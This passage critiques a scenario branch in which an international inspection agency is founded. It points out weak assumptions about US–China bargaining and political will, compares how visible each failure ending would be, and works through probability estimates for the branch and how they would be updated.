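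The table shows that the branch is weakest on political will and the bargain between the two leading powers. The signing depends on both, but the scenario only assumes them, however well it tells the story of the inspectors. The writer can improve the branch most by adding a scene in which Washington gives up something specific to get Chinese sites opened, and by explaining why Congress tolerates it.

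The endings also differ in how easily people would notice them. Everyone would see a country stop declaring its sites. In the verifiability ending, the agency reports good news until the defector speaks, and in the stickiness ending no single event marks the failure. A writer who includes only dramatic failures will make the agency look more reliable than it is.

Suppose the earlier 11.8% also applies to founding this agency. An agency without a cap demands less of its members than Plan A, so its yearly risk of collapse should be lower. At 3.3% a year, the rate from the arms-control record with the NPT included, it has an 82% chance of lasting six years, so the branch has a probability of 9.6%. But it may restrain the two leading powers less. If there is a 40% chance that they open the sites that matter and not just their commercial ones, the main story has a probability of about 3.8%.

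The writer can use the signs to decide when to change these numbers. If an accident like the one in the story happened, the chance of founding the agency would rise from 11.8% to 34%. If the two governments then spent a year failing to agree on a single trial inspection, the writer might lower the estimate for adequate verification from 0.6 to 0.3, which would reduce the chance to 17%.
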